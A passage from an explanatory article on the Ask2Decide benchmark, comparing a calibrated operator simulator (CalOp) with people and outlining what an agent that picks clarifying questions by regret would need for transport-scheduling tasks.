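2. A language model selects the notes that the agent's question is about.
3. A second call to the model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

| Measure | People | Default simulator | CalOp |
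|---|---|---|---|
| Average characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Leaves out the correcting fact after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plan is optimal | 82% | 83% | 77% |
| Loss of final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

Across 11 measures of how operators reply, CalOp differed from people about half as much, on average, as the default simulator did. This probably overstates how closely CalOp matches people, because some of the replies in the comparison were also used to set its rates, and Tang and colleagues developed several versions before choosing this one. But the default simulator was closer to people on the share of final plans that were optimal. In a separate check, 1.1 percent of CalOp's answers were wrong or invented.

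All the results for the four models come from CalOp, but the main finding doesn't depend on it. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the 24 smaller tasks, the first plan was unworkable on 16 tasks with CalOp and 14 with the default simulator. When the operator gave all the facts at the start, the first plan was unworkable on only one or two tasks.

The human sessions were easier than real work because participants had the hidden facts in front of them, could see whether a plan was correct, and could get hints about which note a question concerned. Tang and colleagues provided this help to put participants in the position of an expert. But a real dispatcher has to remember that vehicle 1 is due back early, and may forget or get the time wrong. The study shows how people pass on facts they have in front of them, but not how often they would recall those facts correctly.

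### What a regret-guided questioner would need

None of the four models chose its questions by regret. Ask2Decide uses regret only to label the facts, so the results don't show whether choosing questions by regret would work better. Tang and colleagues suggest that the solver could also rank possible questions, and call a regret-guided agent a natural baseline for future tests. But the solver that labels the facts has the operator's notes, which an agent would not have.

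The agent would need a list of facts that might be missing. About two thirds of the hidden facts change a number in the records or make a recorded vehicle, road or worker unavailable. An agent could find such facts by checking the records item by item. The rest add a rule or change the goal. For example, nothing in the ride-scheduling records suggests a 25-minute limit, so the agent would have to know that transport services often have such rules.

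A language model can suggest what might be missing, as one does in REVOIR, the value-of-information assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built. Ge and colleagues also tested an agent that lists possible gaps before choosing a question. When it offered the user multiple-choice answers, it found every important missing requirement in 67.5 percent of runs, compared with 50.6 percent for an agent without the list. However, it asked 10 questions per run instead of 2.4. With open questions, the list raised the success rate only from 47.2 to 53.8 percent, and the agent stopped too early in 41 percent of runs.

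A regret-guided agent would also need a plausible range for each fact. Without one, almost every unknown could make the plan unworkable and would have a regret close to 1. *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*, a 2020 paper, develops methods for choosing which unknown quantities to observe, including when the aim is to limit worst-case regret. These methods take the unknown quantities and their possible values as given, but an agent in Ask2Decide has to work them out for itself. Records of past changes could help it estimate the ranges. For instance, if return times usually move by less than an hour, the agent can ignore any vehicle with more than an hour to spare.

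The agent would then have to turn the answers into a better plan. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) had language models play a version of Battleship in which a partner answers yes-or-no questions about hidden ships. Choosing the most informative question improved the targeting scores of two weaker models by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The improvement was much larger when a program also tracked which boards fitted the answers, picked the shots and decided when to ask, and one model's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76. The program had to generate possible boards, which is easy in Battleship, but generating possible versions of a transport company's day is much harder.

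With 30 candidate facts, there are over a billion combinations of what the agent might already know. Instead of covering them all, the agent could recalculate regret after each answer, as in the made-up example, and score facts in groups. The simulated operator accepts questions about up to three objects at once, so the agent could ask together about facts that don't reduce regret on their own. Thirty facts form only 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, although each group requires several runs of the solver.

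Finally, the agent would have to allow for incomplete replies. If an operator rejects plan 1 without giving a reason, the cause could be vehicle 1's return time or the bridge, but not the ride limit, because the plan's longest ride is only 20 minutes. The agent should ask about the return time and the bridge before it submits another plan.
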